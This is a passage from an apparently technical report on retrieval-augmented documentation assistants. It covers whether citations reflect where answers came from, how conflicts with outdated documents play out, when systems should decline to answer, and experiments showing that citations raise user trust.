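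They also acknowledge that the planted words are in the altered document, so a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to cite the passages. A citation that moves also does not show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken the name from the Ledger article and then placed the citation by matching words.

### Removing passages to see what changes

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "corroborative" attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from "contributive" attribution, which finds sources that led the model to write it. Its method measures the contributive kind by removing random sets of sentences from the model's input and checking how likely the model then is to produce the same statement.

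Number the input sentences from 1 to *d*, and let *v*ᵢ be 1 if sentence *i* stays in and 0 if it is removed. Let *f* be the probability of the original statement given the sentences that remain. ContextCite calculates *f* for a few dozen random selections and fits a simple formula to the results:

log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of sentence *i*. A large positive weight means the statement becomes much less likely without that sentence. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 selections were enough to find the two sentences out of 98 that mattered.

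On three sets of summarising and question-answering tasks, removing the sentences that ContextCite scored highest generally lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as removing those chosen by rival methods. The approach can also show where the model misread a source. If the model misunderstands a sentence in the manual, no page supports the claim, but removing that sentence should still make the claim less likely.

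The method has trouble when the model can produce the answer without the page. Suppose the probability of "30 days" is 98% with the deletion page and 95% without it. The deletion page then gets a score near zero, and so does the irrelevant billing page. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives an example from the documentation of pandas, a programming library. A passage correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x, but it may get a low score because the model learned this in training.

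To test the problem, Trinh and colleagues trained models on one collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them passages from that collection and from another they had not seen. They tried to sort the passages into the two groups using scores from ContextCite and three similar methods. The best result was 52% correct, when guessing would give 50%. The test does not directly measure unfaithful citations, because a model that saw a passage in training may not be answering from memory. It does show that an operator can't tell from a low score whether a passage was irrelevant or already familiar to the model.

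### Changing the page and asking again

An operator can test whether answers follow the manual by changing the manual and asking again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this kind of test on retrieved Wikipedia passages in *Cited but Unused*. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in all the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from the model's memory if it repeated the original.

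Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that gave a clear result came from the model's memory. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of these claims, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages. For example, when asked when the Seljuk Empire began, the model answered 1037 and cited two passages that had been altered to give the date as 1866.

The rate depends on how far the new value is from the original. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably good behavior, so the lower figure is a better guide to what happens when a company changes 30 days to 45. An early version of the experiment left the original dates in the passage titles, which more than doubled the rate for this model, to 18.7%. All six models are small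 by current standards, and the rate for a commercial assistant could be quite different.

A model that can answer from memory may still follow the page it is given. The same Qwen model could produce 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. It was still more likely to answer from memory on those 220 claims (13.2%) than on the rest (2.9%). Answers that cite a famous programming library's documentation are therefore probably more likely to come from memory than answers that cite a small company's manual.

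Abbas and colleagues also found that support-checking software did no better than chance at identifying claims the model made from memory, and that ContextCite did no better on the one model they tried. They argue that the support checks failed because a model chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument in ordinary use, because a support check can't detect a claim from memory when the cited page agrees with it. But it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory, and a good checker should have caught them. The experiment mostly shows that the small checking models they used tend to miss changed dates.

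### When the page and the model's memory disagree

Older studies of such conflicts gave very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In a 2021 experiment, models kept to their memory 47% of the time after researchers swapped names in a passage. In a 2024 experiment, models followed fluently written false passages 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the kind of task also has an effect, with conflicts affecting models least when the task required no factual knowledge.

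Real changes to documents are more relevant here than invented errors. For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official answer had changed. Four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials, which is encouraging for an assistant with a well-kept manual. But when told to follow an outdated document, they abandoned a previously correct answer in 17% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the field. The rates were lowest in software, at 17% to 35%. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

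An answer with a faithful citation can therefore still be wrong. Even without an instruction to trust the document, an outdated document overturned 30% of one model's correct answers and 37% of another's. With the instruction, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Telling a model to use only the manual, as GOV.UK Chat's instructions do, also gives any outdated page more influence.

Dates on the documents did little to help. In a separate test on 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and varied the date of the question. The models barely changed their answers until the text stated when the old rule stopped applying. The two larger models then switched to the current answer in at least 47 of the 50 cases. A manual's editors could write "applies only up to version 2.0" in the section itself, so that the search retrieves it along with the rule.

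Models can also misread a current page. In an example from *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), Google's Gemini correctly recalled that a set of official rules took effect on 5 June 2016. But when given the official notification, it misread a date in the Bangla calendar and answered 2 June.

### Whether users need to know

When a user checks a single fact against the cited page, it hardly matters whether the model got its answer from that page. If someone asks how long the company keeps deleted records and the linked page confirms the model's answer of 30 days, they can rely on the page rather than the answer once they have read it. Even an unfaithful citation has then taken them to the right place.

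The objection is weaker when documents change and people don't check every answer. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers come from memory and all of them agree with the manual. An audit of whether the cited pages support the answers would find no errors. If the company then changed the values behind 200 answers, about ten would still give the old value, assuming answers from memory are spread evenly. A user who had checked the assistant several times and found it reliable would have no warning. The company could catch these answers by checking each new one against the current page, but only if the checker can detect a changed number.

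If a company advertises that its assistant answers only from the manual, showing that the manual supports the answers cannot prove the claim, because the claim is about where the answers came from. The company can test it by altering a private copy of the manual. For example, if the manual says 30 days, the company can change the number to 35 wherever it appears, including headings, and ask the assistant again using that copy. If the assistant still answers 30, the advertisement is false for that question, even if the published page fully supports the answer.

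### What an honest label would say

The wording beside a link should depend on what the operator has established about the statement.

| What the operator knows | Honest label |
|---|---|
| The statement changes when the page changes, or the software copied its words from the page | "Drawn from" |
| The page supports the statement, but its origin is unknown | "Agrees with" |
| The search found no passage that supports the statement | "No source found" |

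"Drawn from" is the hardest label to justify. Altering the passages and generating a second answer takes time, and faster methods are not yet accurate enough. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's predictions with and without the passages. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged came from the model's memory. If missing such a claim does *c* times as much harm as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when that share exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful and 25% when a missed claim is three times as harmful. Even in the second case, flagging helped substantially with only one of the six models.

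Asking the model where its answer came from is not a safe way to find out. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models this after they had answered from a short document or from memory. Their replies depended on internal traces left from producing the answer, and replacing the document afterwards did not change the replies. So the models were doing more than comparing the answer with the document afresh. But the traces may record only that a supporting document was available, and Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such replies are generally accurate.

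For most assistants, "agrees with" is the strongest label the operator can defend, and only after checking that the page supports the answer. Without that check, a label like GOV.UK Chat's earlier "check this answer" is safer because it doesn't imply that the page supports the answer or that the answer came from it. "No source found" should not imply that the statement is false or came from memory, since the search may have missed the right page.

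An answer such as "30 days, and support staff can restore them" needs a separate label for each claim.

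## What the answer leaves out, and when to decline

Accurate labels on every claim would not help a customer on the Basic plan who reads "30 days", because the model left out the sentence that customer needs, and a missing sentence can't be labeled. For a customer on a full plan, "30 days" is complete, so whether the answer has a gap in coverage depends on who asks.

Coverage is harder to measure than support because someone, usually a subject expert, has to know what a complete answer would contain.

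### Four gaps

An answer can fall short in four ways, and each calls for a different message to the user:

- A missing exception, such as the Basic plan's 7 days.
- A superseded version, such as the old page's 14 days.
- An unanswered part. A customer asks how long the company keeps deleted records and whether support staff can restore them, and the answer deals only with the period.
- A question outside the documents. A customer asks what happens to the records if the company is sold, and the manual has no page on that.

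Users know what they asked, so they can notice when part of it goes unanswered, but they can't tell from the answer alone that an exception is missing or a newer version exists.

A superseded page caused an error in a Google AI overview in early 2026. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a search for the cost of setting up a charity in the UK. (DBT is the UK's Department for Business and Trade.) The overview gave £40 by post or £13 online, but since 1 February 2026, incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online. The main GOV.UK page on registering a company was correct, but the overview drew on an unmaintained GOV.UK page that mentioned charities and so matched the question more closely. Restricting the search to official pages would not have prevented the error, and removing withdrawn pages, as GOV.UK Chat does, would have prevented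 it only if someone had withdrawn this one.

The department then looked for guidance pages that had no owner, no updates in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time, and immediately found 150. Such pages did little harm while hardly anyone read them, but AI search can now pass their contents on to many people.

### A tax group's test of GOV.UK Chat

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people in the UK, asked GOV.UK Chat common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers, and Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) presented the same findings to tax professionals in July.

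One question was whether someone who had received £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly gave the threshold for registering, £10,000 of savings income. It added that other circumstances might still require a return and explained how HMRC, the tax authority, collects tax from people who don't file one. LITRG found this answer comprehensive and useful.

Another question was whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot answered that no tax would be due. This was wrong because it left out the UK rule that generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value. Under that rule, the giver may owe tax even though the sister paid nothing.

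The third question came from someone with a pension of £33,000 who asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment. The chatbot began with an unqualified "No", but the charge depends on total taxable income and applies above £35,000. Although the answer later suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance, a person with another £3,000 of taxable income would have to repay, and might stop reading after the first line. It would be safer to state the condition first: "You must repay it if your total taxable income is over £35,000. Your pension alone is below that."

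Longer answers do not reliably fix omissions. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute tested general chatbots with more than 22,000 prompts about UK public services. The chatbots' long replies often made the key facts hard to find.

LITRG ran a small test that covered only tax, and it chose which answers to publish. Its impression was that tax answers were less accurate than the government's overall figure. This is a good reason to test tax separately, but it does not establish an error rate.

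### What GOV.UK Chat does when it can't answer fully

Abstention is declining to answer a question, or to answer it in full, because the documents do not settle it. GOV.UK Chat is meant to use only GOV.UK guidance. When that guidance is limited, the assistant's rules allow a partial answer that acknowledges the limit, or no answer. The Government Digital Service considers either better than misleading the user.

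During the website pilot, some users phrased questions in ways the tool couldn't answer with confidence, and some of these users got no answer. The team then let the tool ask clarifying questions. The Government Digital Service now reports that the tool answers 88% of questions within its scope, which leaves about one in eight unanswered.

If nine in ten answers are accurate, as the government's tests suggest, then out of 100 people with a question in scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. This estimate is rough because the accuracy rate and the answer rate may come from different samples. An operator should publish both rates, because an assistant can raise its accuracy by declining difficult questions.

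In the winter fuel case, a good clarifying question would have been "Do you have any income besides your pension?" But the user's question doesn't look ambiguous, so the model has to identify that the rule depends on total income before it can detect that a fact is missing.

A user who gets no answer may also not know why. The guidance may not exist, the question may have been unclear, or the filter may have blocked a finished answer. Rephrasing helps if the question was unclear but wastes time if no guidance exists.

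### Whether the passages are enough

To decline at the right time, a system has to judge whether the retrieved passages answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, defines passages as sufficient if the information in them allows a plausible answer to the question. Unlike a check of whether passages support an answer, a sufficiency check needs only the question and the passages, so software can run it before the model writes anything.

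In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the passage places Ali in Paris. The passage is insufficient because Paris could be the one in France or the one in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Passages can be sufficient without being correct or complete. The old page with the 14-day period is sufficient under this definition. So is a passage that contains only "30 days", since nothing in it indicates that some customers have a shorter period. A sufficiency check can catch questions the documents don't cover, but it will often miss exceptions and outdated versions.

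Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the passages were sufficient in 93% of 115 difficult, human-labelled examples. An operator could use such a check to make the assistant decline whenever the passages are insufficient, but this would discard many right answers. The leading models Joren and colleagues tested were right 35% to 62% of the time even with insufficient passages, partly because they had learned the answer in training and partly because some questions had only two possible answers. Losing these answers matters less for a documentation assistant, because its users could not confirm them from the cited page.

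Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency check with the model's rating of its own confidence. This raised the share of right answers among those given by 2% to 10%. (Researchers who study abstention often call the share of questions answered "coverage", which is a different use of the word.)

A passage can also be accurate and relevant but too general. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, give the example of a question about which disease lovastatin treats. The answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage mentions only the broader family, hyperlipidemia. They gave models multiple-choice questions of this kind, with "not enough information" as an option. When the passage mentioned neither the disease nor its family, Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.8% of the time and was wrong 2.5% of the time. When the passage named only the family, the model declined 55.3% of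 the time and was wrong 18.1% of the time.

Across three models of about this size, models declined 13.8 percentage points less often when pages named only the family, after adjusting for differences between the questions. About half of the extra answers were wrong. Explicitly instructing the models to decline in such cases did not solve the problem. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found a related limit in small models, where instructions to decline failed when passages were misleading but not when they were missing. Similarly, a product manual page about "paid plans" in general might lead a model to guess the rule for one particular plan.

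### Whether searching makes models decline less often

Joren and colleagues found that models declined fewer questions when they had passages to read. The share declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models. The passages made some of the questions answerable, and declining those less often is an improvement. To find out whether searching does harm, researchers need to test models on questions they should decline.

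*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because they had no known answer, rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or lacked a necessary detail. Searching raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it.

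Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, found the opposite for a first search. They gave 27 models documentation for Minecraft as it stood in March 2025 and asked about things added later. On average, the models correctly said they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without documents and 56.4% after one search. When the models could request up to two more searches, the figure fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%.

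The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. A model can detect the false premise in a question about tigers' eggs without documents, and search results may only distract it. A question about "copper horse armor" in Minecraft looks normal, so a model is more likely to detect that it lacks the answer after reading pages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond armor but no copper. Questions to a documentation assistant are more often of the second type, so a first search is likely to help it decline. Both studies suggest that repeated searching has a drawback. Xie and colleagues let the model o4-mini search up to 19 times and found that it correctly declined less and less often as searches increased, while its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven.

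Questions that lack a detail are the hardest for models to handle. In the test by Xie and colleagues, models correctly held back from answering only 27.7% of them without search and 22.0% with it. One such question asks for the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state. The winter fuel question has the same problem, because the user mentioned a pension but not their total income. Many rules in official guidance depend on facts users may not think to mention.

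Using a newer or larger model does not reliably solve the problem either. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and whether it correctly declined to answer, although larger models answered more accurately.

### The price of declining

A system that declines more often also declines questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined although the passages were sufficient. The rate was 12% for one large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, and tended to be higher for smaller models. Training a model to decline can make this much worse. Thakur and colleagues found that Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained this way, correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

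Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, measured the trade-off at several settings. The model lists the facts it needs for an answer, rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. Şenol tested this on eleven models with 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, without documents. The table shows the average results per 1,000 questions. About one reply per thousand was unreadable whenever a threshold applied.

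| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers lost per wrong one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 869 | 131 | 0 | |
| 0.50 | 836 | 109 | 54 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 832 | 105 | 62 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 787 | 89 | 123 | 2.0 |

The last column compares each threshold with answering everything, so it doesn't show how sharply the tradeoff worsens at the high end. Moving from 0.80 to 0.90 loses another 45 right answers and avoids only 16 more wrong ones, or 2.8 right answers lost for each wrong one avoided. That is still far better than declining at random, which would lose 6.6, so the confidence ratings contain useful information.

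When Şenol put 300 harder questions from real searches to five models, declining lost far fewer right answers for each wrong one avoided. Per 1,000 questions, the 0.90 threshold cut wrong answers from 412 to 274 and right answers from 588 to 556, or roughly one right answer lost for every four wrong ones avoided. An operator could therefore set a stricter threshold for topics where the assistant often makes mistakes, and a looser one elsewhere.

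The best threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. The total score is then the number of right answers minus *c* times the number of wrong ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent measure. Answering beats declining everything only if the share of right answers among those given is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With Şenol's results for the misconception questions, the scores per 1,000 are:

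| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer everything | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 738 | 727 | 698 |
| 2 points | 607 | 622 | 609 |
| 5 points | 214 | 307 | 342 |
| 10 points | −441 | −218 | −103 |

If a wrong answer only cancels out a right one, the system should answer every question. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, the 0.80 threshold scores best, and if it loses 5 points, the 0.90 threshold does. With a 10-point penalty, every setting scores below zero, so the system would do better to decline every question and send people to the documents.

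In practice, declining to answer is rarely worth zero. It helps the user if it comes with a link to the right page or a phone number. It can do harm if the user then turns to a general chatbot, because the ones the Open Data Institute tested attempted every question and rarely admitted that they didn't know.

### Scope, dates and versions

An interface can tell users about each of the four gaps, but only if the operator has the necessary information.

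| Gap | What the interface can show | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Missing exception | "30 days, or 7 days on the Basic plan" | A search that finds the exception and a model that keeps it |
| Superseded version | "This page applies to version 2.0. The current version is 3.1." | A version number or end date stored with each page |
| Unanswered part | "I found nothing about whether support staff can restore records." | A check of the answer against each part of the question |
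| Outside the documents | "I found no page on this. I can search the manual but not customer contracts." | A list of what the index includes |

Version and scope labels are easy to add because they come from records that the operator can keep for every page. Showing an exception that the answer left out is harder, because the software has to find it first.

A scope label should be specific. Tax Adviser notes that GOV.UK Chat searches general GOV.UK guidance but not HMRC's tax manuals, which are more detailed. Someone who gets no answer to an unusual tax question would benefit from knowing that. According to *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025), the links under each answer have the heading "GOV.UK pages used in this answer", but this heading gives no information about documents the tool couldn't search.

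Dates need similar care, because a page can have several: when someone last edited it, when someone last checked it and when its rule took effect. A recent edit may only have fixed a spelling mistake, and an old page may still be right. Press releases are clearly dated, but Di Tunno has found AI tools using figures from them after the main guidance had changed.

DBT is testing a grey box that marks a page as reviewed and up to date and gives the month of its next review. The department plans to review these pages at least every six months. So far, every participant in its user research has said that the box makes them more likely to use and trust the page. This does not show that the box helps people avoid outdated information. An unmaintained box could make an old page look current, although an attentive reader might notice that the next review date had passed.

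Users can also miss warnings on the source page. DBT had seen research participants skip the banner on withdrawn pages, which is one reason it chose to redirect the 150 old pages instead of marking them as withdrawn. A documentation assistant could put the review date or version number beside its link, where users would see it without opening the page.

### "No answer found" and "the answer is no"

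Thakur and colleagues asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4, but the documentation the models could search was older than the item. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text it was given did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B called the armor "not a recognized item in the game" and answered 0. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure even if the item really doesn't exist, because old documents can't establish that.

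More reasoning does not necessarily help a model decline when it should. When models had no documents, turning on step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced correct declining in 8 of 13 models, most often because they denied the question's premise instead of admitting they didn't know. With documents, the effect varied by model.

How an assistant reports an empty search affects what users do next. Suppose a customer asks whether deleted attachments can be recovered, and the search finds nothing about attachments. If the assistant replies "No", the customer will probably give up, but if it replies "I found nothing about attachments in the manual", the customer can ask support staff before the retention period ends.

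Even "the manual doesn't cover this" may be too strong, because the search can miss a passage that exists. In the Minecraft test, the standard search missed the passage with the answer for 9% of the answerable questions. "I found nothing" is still true when that happens. An answer of "no" also needs a passage that supports it. To tell someone that no capital gains tax arises on a house given to a sister, an assistant would need guidance that rules out the tax for such gifts.

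## Why a citation makes an answer look checked

GOV.UK Chat gives links with every answer, including wrong answers such as its advice on the house given to a sister. A reader could easily assume from the links that somebody had checked the answer against official guidance, although the tool never claims this. Implied authority is reliability or official standing that an interface suggests without stating it. Logos and a confident tone can create it too, but links should be treated separately because they look like evidence.

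The case against links has four steps:

- In ordinary writing, a citation conveys that the author read the source and found support in it.
- Readers carry this expectation over to answers that software writes.
- Often neither a person nor a program has compared the cited page with the answer.
- The link therefore conveys more than is true.

### What a citation conveys in ordinary writing

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how speakers convey things they don't say. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver assumes that the passer-by is trying to help, and the remark would be pointless if the garage were closed, so the driver concludes that it is probably open, even though the passer-by hasn't said so. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. It depends on shared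 expectations, including that people make relevant remarks and have evidence for what they claim.

Grice's reasoning about conversation also applies to citations. Suppose an engineer writes that a backup takes four hours and cites page 12 of the manual. The engineer has not claimed to have read page 12, but the citation would be pointless if that page were about something else, so a colleague concludes that the engineer looked and found the figure there.

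Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The passer-by can add that the garage may be closed, and the engineer can add "but I haven't read page 12". The engineer's remark is odd but not contradictory, so the reference only implied that the engineer had read the page. Some human authors do cite works they have never opened, but a reader who found out would feel misled, which suggests that readers expect authors to have read what they cite.

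A citation can imply that an answer was checked even if implicature depends on a speaker's intentions and a language model has none. The company that runs the assistant has intentions, and it chose to put links under the answers. Readers can also draw the inference whether or not anyone meant them to.

### Whether readers expect the same of software

Some people clearly take a citation as a sign that an answer has been checked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One said that a citation "kind of implies" that the information came from that source. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users, one of whom said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". That person had followed links from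 AI tools to websites that didn't exist, but evidently still had this impression.

Some readers also treat a lack of links as a reason to doubt an answer. In a larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 of 308 participants wrote that they had given a different answer from the model's when it offered no sources, and one called the lack of links "a red flag".

These comments show that some people make this inference, but not how common it is. Knowledge of language models may weaken it. Three of the 16 people who thought aloud knew a lot about these models, and they firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT's replies explain how it reached its answers.

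### Whether anyone has checked

GOV.UK Chat's model writes the list of sources itself, and the public record shows no human reviewer other than the user. Van Dort and Heuss say that RAG in general makes the "critical, unverified assumption" that the cited document influenced the statement.

An operator may run checks that it doesn't publish, so this step of the argument holds for many assistants but not all. Testing a sample of answers, as the Government Digital Service does, is also a kind of checking. The operator learns from it how often answers stick to their sources, but a user still can't tell whether the answer they are reading does.

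A link usually misleads readers more about whether anyone checked the claim than about whether the page supports it. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, a cited page directly stated about 85% of the claims, so a reader who assumes that the page supports the claim will be right most of the time. But nobody has confirmed that it does, and assuming otherwise does harm in the remaining cases, which look just like the others.

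### Trust cues that track reliability and those that don't

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) offers a theory of how people come to trust AI systems. A trust cue is any feature of an interface that people use to judge reliability. People can carefully weigh the information a cue provides, or they can apply a rule of thumb, such as "trust the authority on the subject". They tend to use rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge or the motivation for careful study. Users of a documentation assistant often lack both. Many ask it a question because they don't know the manual and would rather not read it.

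Rules of thumb can be useful, since nobody can examine everything and many of these rules work well when the cue is linked to reliability. Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" if the system's builders use it truthfully, it reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, and it leads users to trust the system about as much as the system deserves.

A page that supports an answer is a good reason to believe it, so it seems too harsh to call a link to an external website a cue that shapes trust without reflecting the quality of the model. But a citation is only a good cue if it appears more often with supported answers than with unsupported ones, or if users react differently to good and bad citations.

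A direct way to test users' reactions to a cue is to change the quality of what the cue should reflect and see whether their trust changes. For citations, this means replacing good links with bad ones.

### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust in a chatbot's replies, using zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. They recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each person asked the chatbot ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. The citations appeared as numbers after the text, and hovering over a number showed a web address.

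The software found relevant citations by searching Google with the finished reply and taking the top results. For random citations, it used web addresses it had found for other participants' questions. Even the relevant pages were therefore not the source of the reply, and the experiment included no check that they supported it.

| Citations | Replies | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
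| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points, and four more added only 0.07, which could easily be chance. The total gain is modest, about a sixth of a standard deviation, because the ratings varied a lot from reply to reply. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

In an analysis that adjusted for age, education and other traits, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones lowered it by 0.27 compared with relevant ones, so participants took some account of quality. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations over none, while the raw averages imply a gain closer to 0.26.

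The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". Ding and colleagues do not report a direct test of random citations against none across all replies. They did run that test on the replies whose citations participants had checked, and found no significant difference (7.55 for random citations, 7.73 for none). The safest reading is that random citations did no detectable harm to trust and may have raised it slightly.

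Participants checked the citations in 193 of the 1,976 replies that had them, just under 10%, and gave lower trust ratings when they checked. Doubt may have led them to check, since participants decided for themselves when to do so and someone who already doubts a reply has more reason to look. To find out whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to assign people at random to check or not.

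Some evidence suggests that checking itself had little effect on trust. When participants checked a random citation, their trust in the next few replies did not fall significantly. A "check" meant only seeing the page's address, not reading the page.

### The same text, presented in six ways

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 adults who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They collected answers to nine questions from Google's AI Overviews and never changed the text. Five questions came from policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and four concerned inflation, jobs lost to AI, vaccines and climate change.

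Each participant saw all nine answers in one of six formats. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale. The trust score is the average of these ratings, with bias reversed. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share each answer with a friend. The table compares each format with the plain AI answer, and asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant in the main analysis.

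| Format | What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | Links to web pages | +0.09* | +0.12* |
| Confidence highlighting | Color on well-supported or doubtful statements | −0.16* | −0.18* |
| Explanation | Google's account of how its AI search works, with pros and cons | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Social feedback | The percentage of users who found such information helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
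| Traditional search | The same text in the style of an ordinary search result, described as not written by AI | +0.04* | +0.14* |

The main analysis again counts every rating separately. As a stricter test, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups 500 times to see how often chance produced effects this large. Chance matched the effect of references on trust 3% of the time, so that result holds up, though less firmly than the main analysis suggests. It matched the effect of traditional search on trust 27% of the time, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the AI label itself lowered trust. The label did make people less willing to share the answer.

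Li and Aral prepared a second version of seven of the answers, replacing one link in each. In five answers the new link was broken, and in the other two it led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in this group saw the bad version of three of the seven answers, chosen at random, and the valid version of the other four. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The data are also consistent with a fall of about 0.05 points, which would be half the gain from having references at all.

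The paper's experiment shows that people rarely notice one bad link among several working ones, which is a problem for anyone who needs that link. It doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose links were all bad, so it doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that references increase trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". In the test by Ding and colleagues, where every address was random, trust fell.

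Two bad examples came from Google's own links. An answer about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and tax cuts, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Li and Aral excluded this answer and one on vaccines from the comparison because neither had a valid version.

Green highlighting marked statements for which Google had probably found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or none. Participants saw both colors on some answers and orange alone on others, and they rated their trust 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both. If each version accounted for about half the ratings, that difference is enough to explain the whole average fall of 0.16. Li and Aral write that both versions reduced trust, but on this estimate the two-color version had very little effect. They also conclude that highlighting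 lowers trust whether confidence is high or low, but their design doesn't support this because nobody saw green alone.

Some loss of trust was justified, because the researchers had found conflicting evidence on the claims marked in orange. But the experiment measured trust in the whole answer, so it can't show whether people doubted the right sentences.

**Explanation and feedback.** The explanation had no effect on average, though trust rose among people who had never used generative AI. The average for social feedback combines two opposite effects, because participants saw a figure between 65% and 95% on some answers and between 5% and 35% on others. Low figures reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones. That is more than twice the effect of references, even though the software picked the percentages at random, regardless of the answer.

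The results section reports no significant difference in the effect of references between frequent and infrequent users of AI, but the conclusion states that references have more effect on people with less AI experience. The supplement gives estimates for separate groups but no test that settles whether they differ, so the finding of no significant difference is safer to rely on. The results do report a larger effect among people who don't work in technology, and the conclusion may refer to this.

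### Evidence from later studies

A large experiment in June 2025 only partly supported this. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with source icons, a display of confidence, both or neither. Ratings of accuracy and trust did not differ significantly between answers with source icons and answers with neither feature.

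Icons in a screenshot are a weaker cue than links, because nobody can open them. Each participant also saw only one answer, so nobody could compare answers with and without sources. Still, with a sample this size, the result suggests that a hint of sources has at most a small effect.

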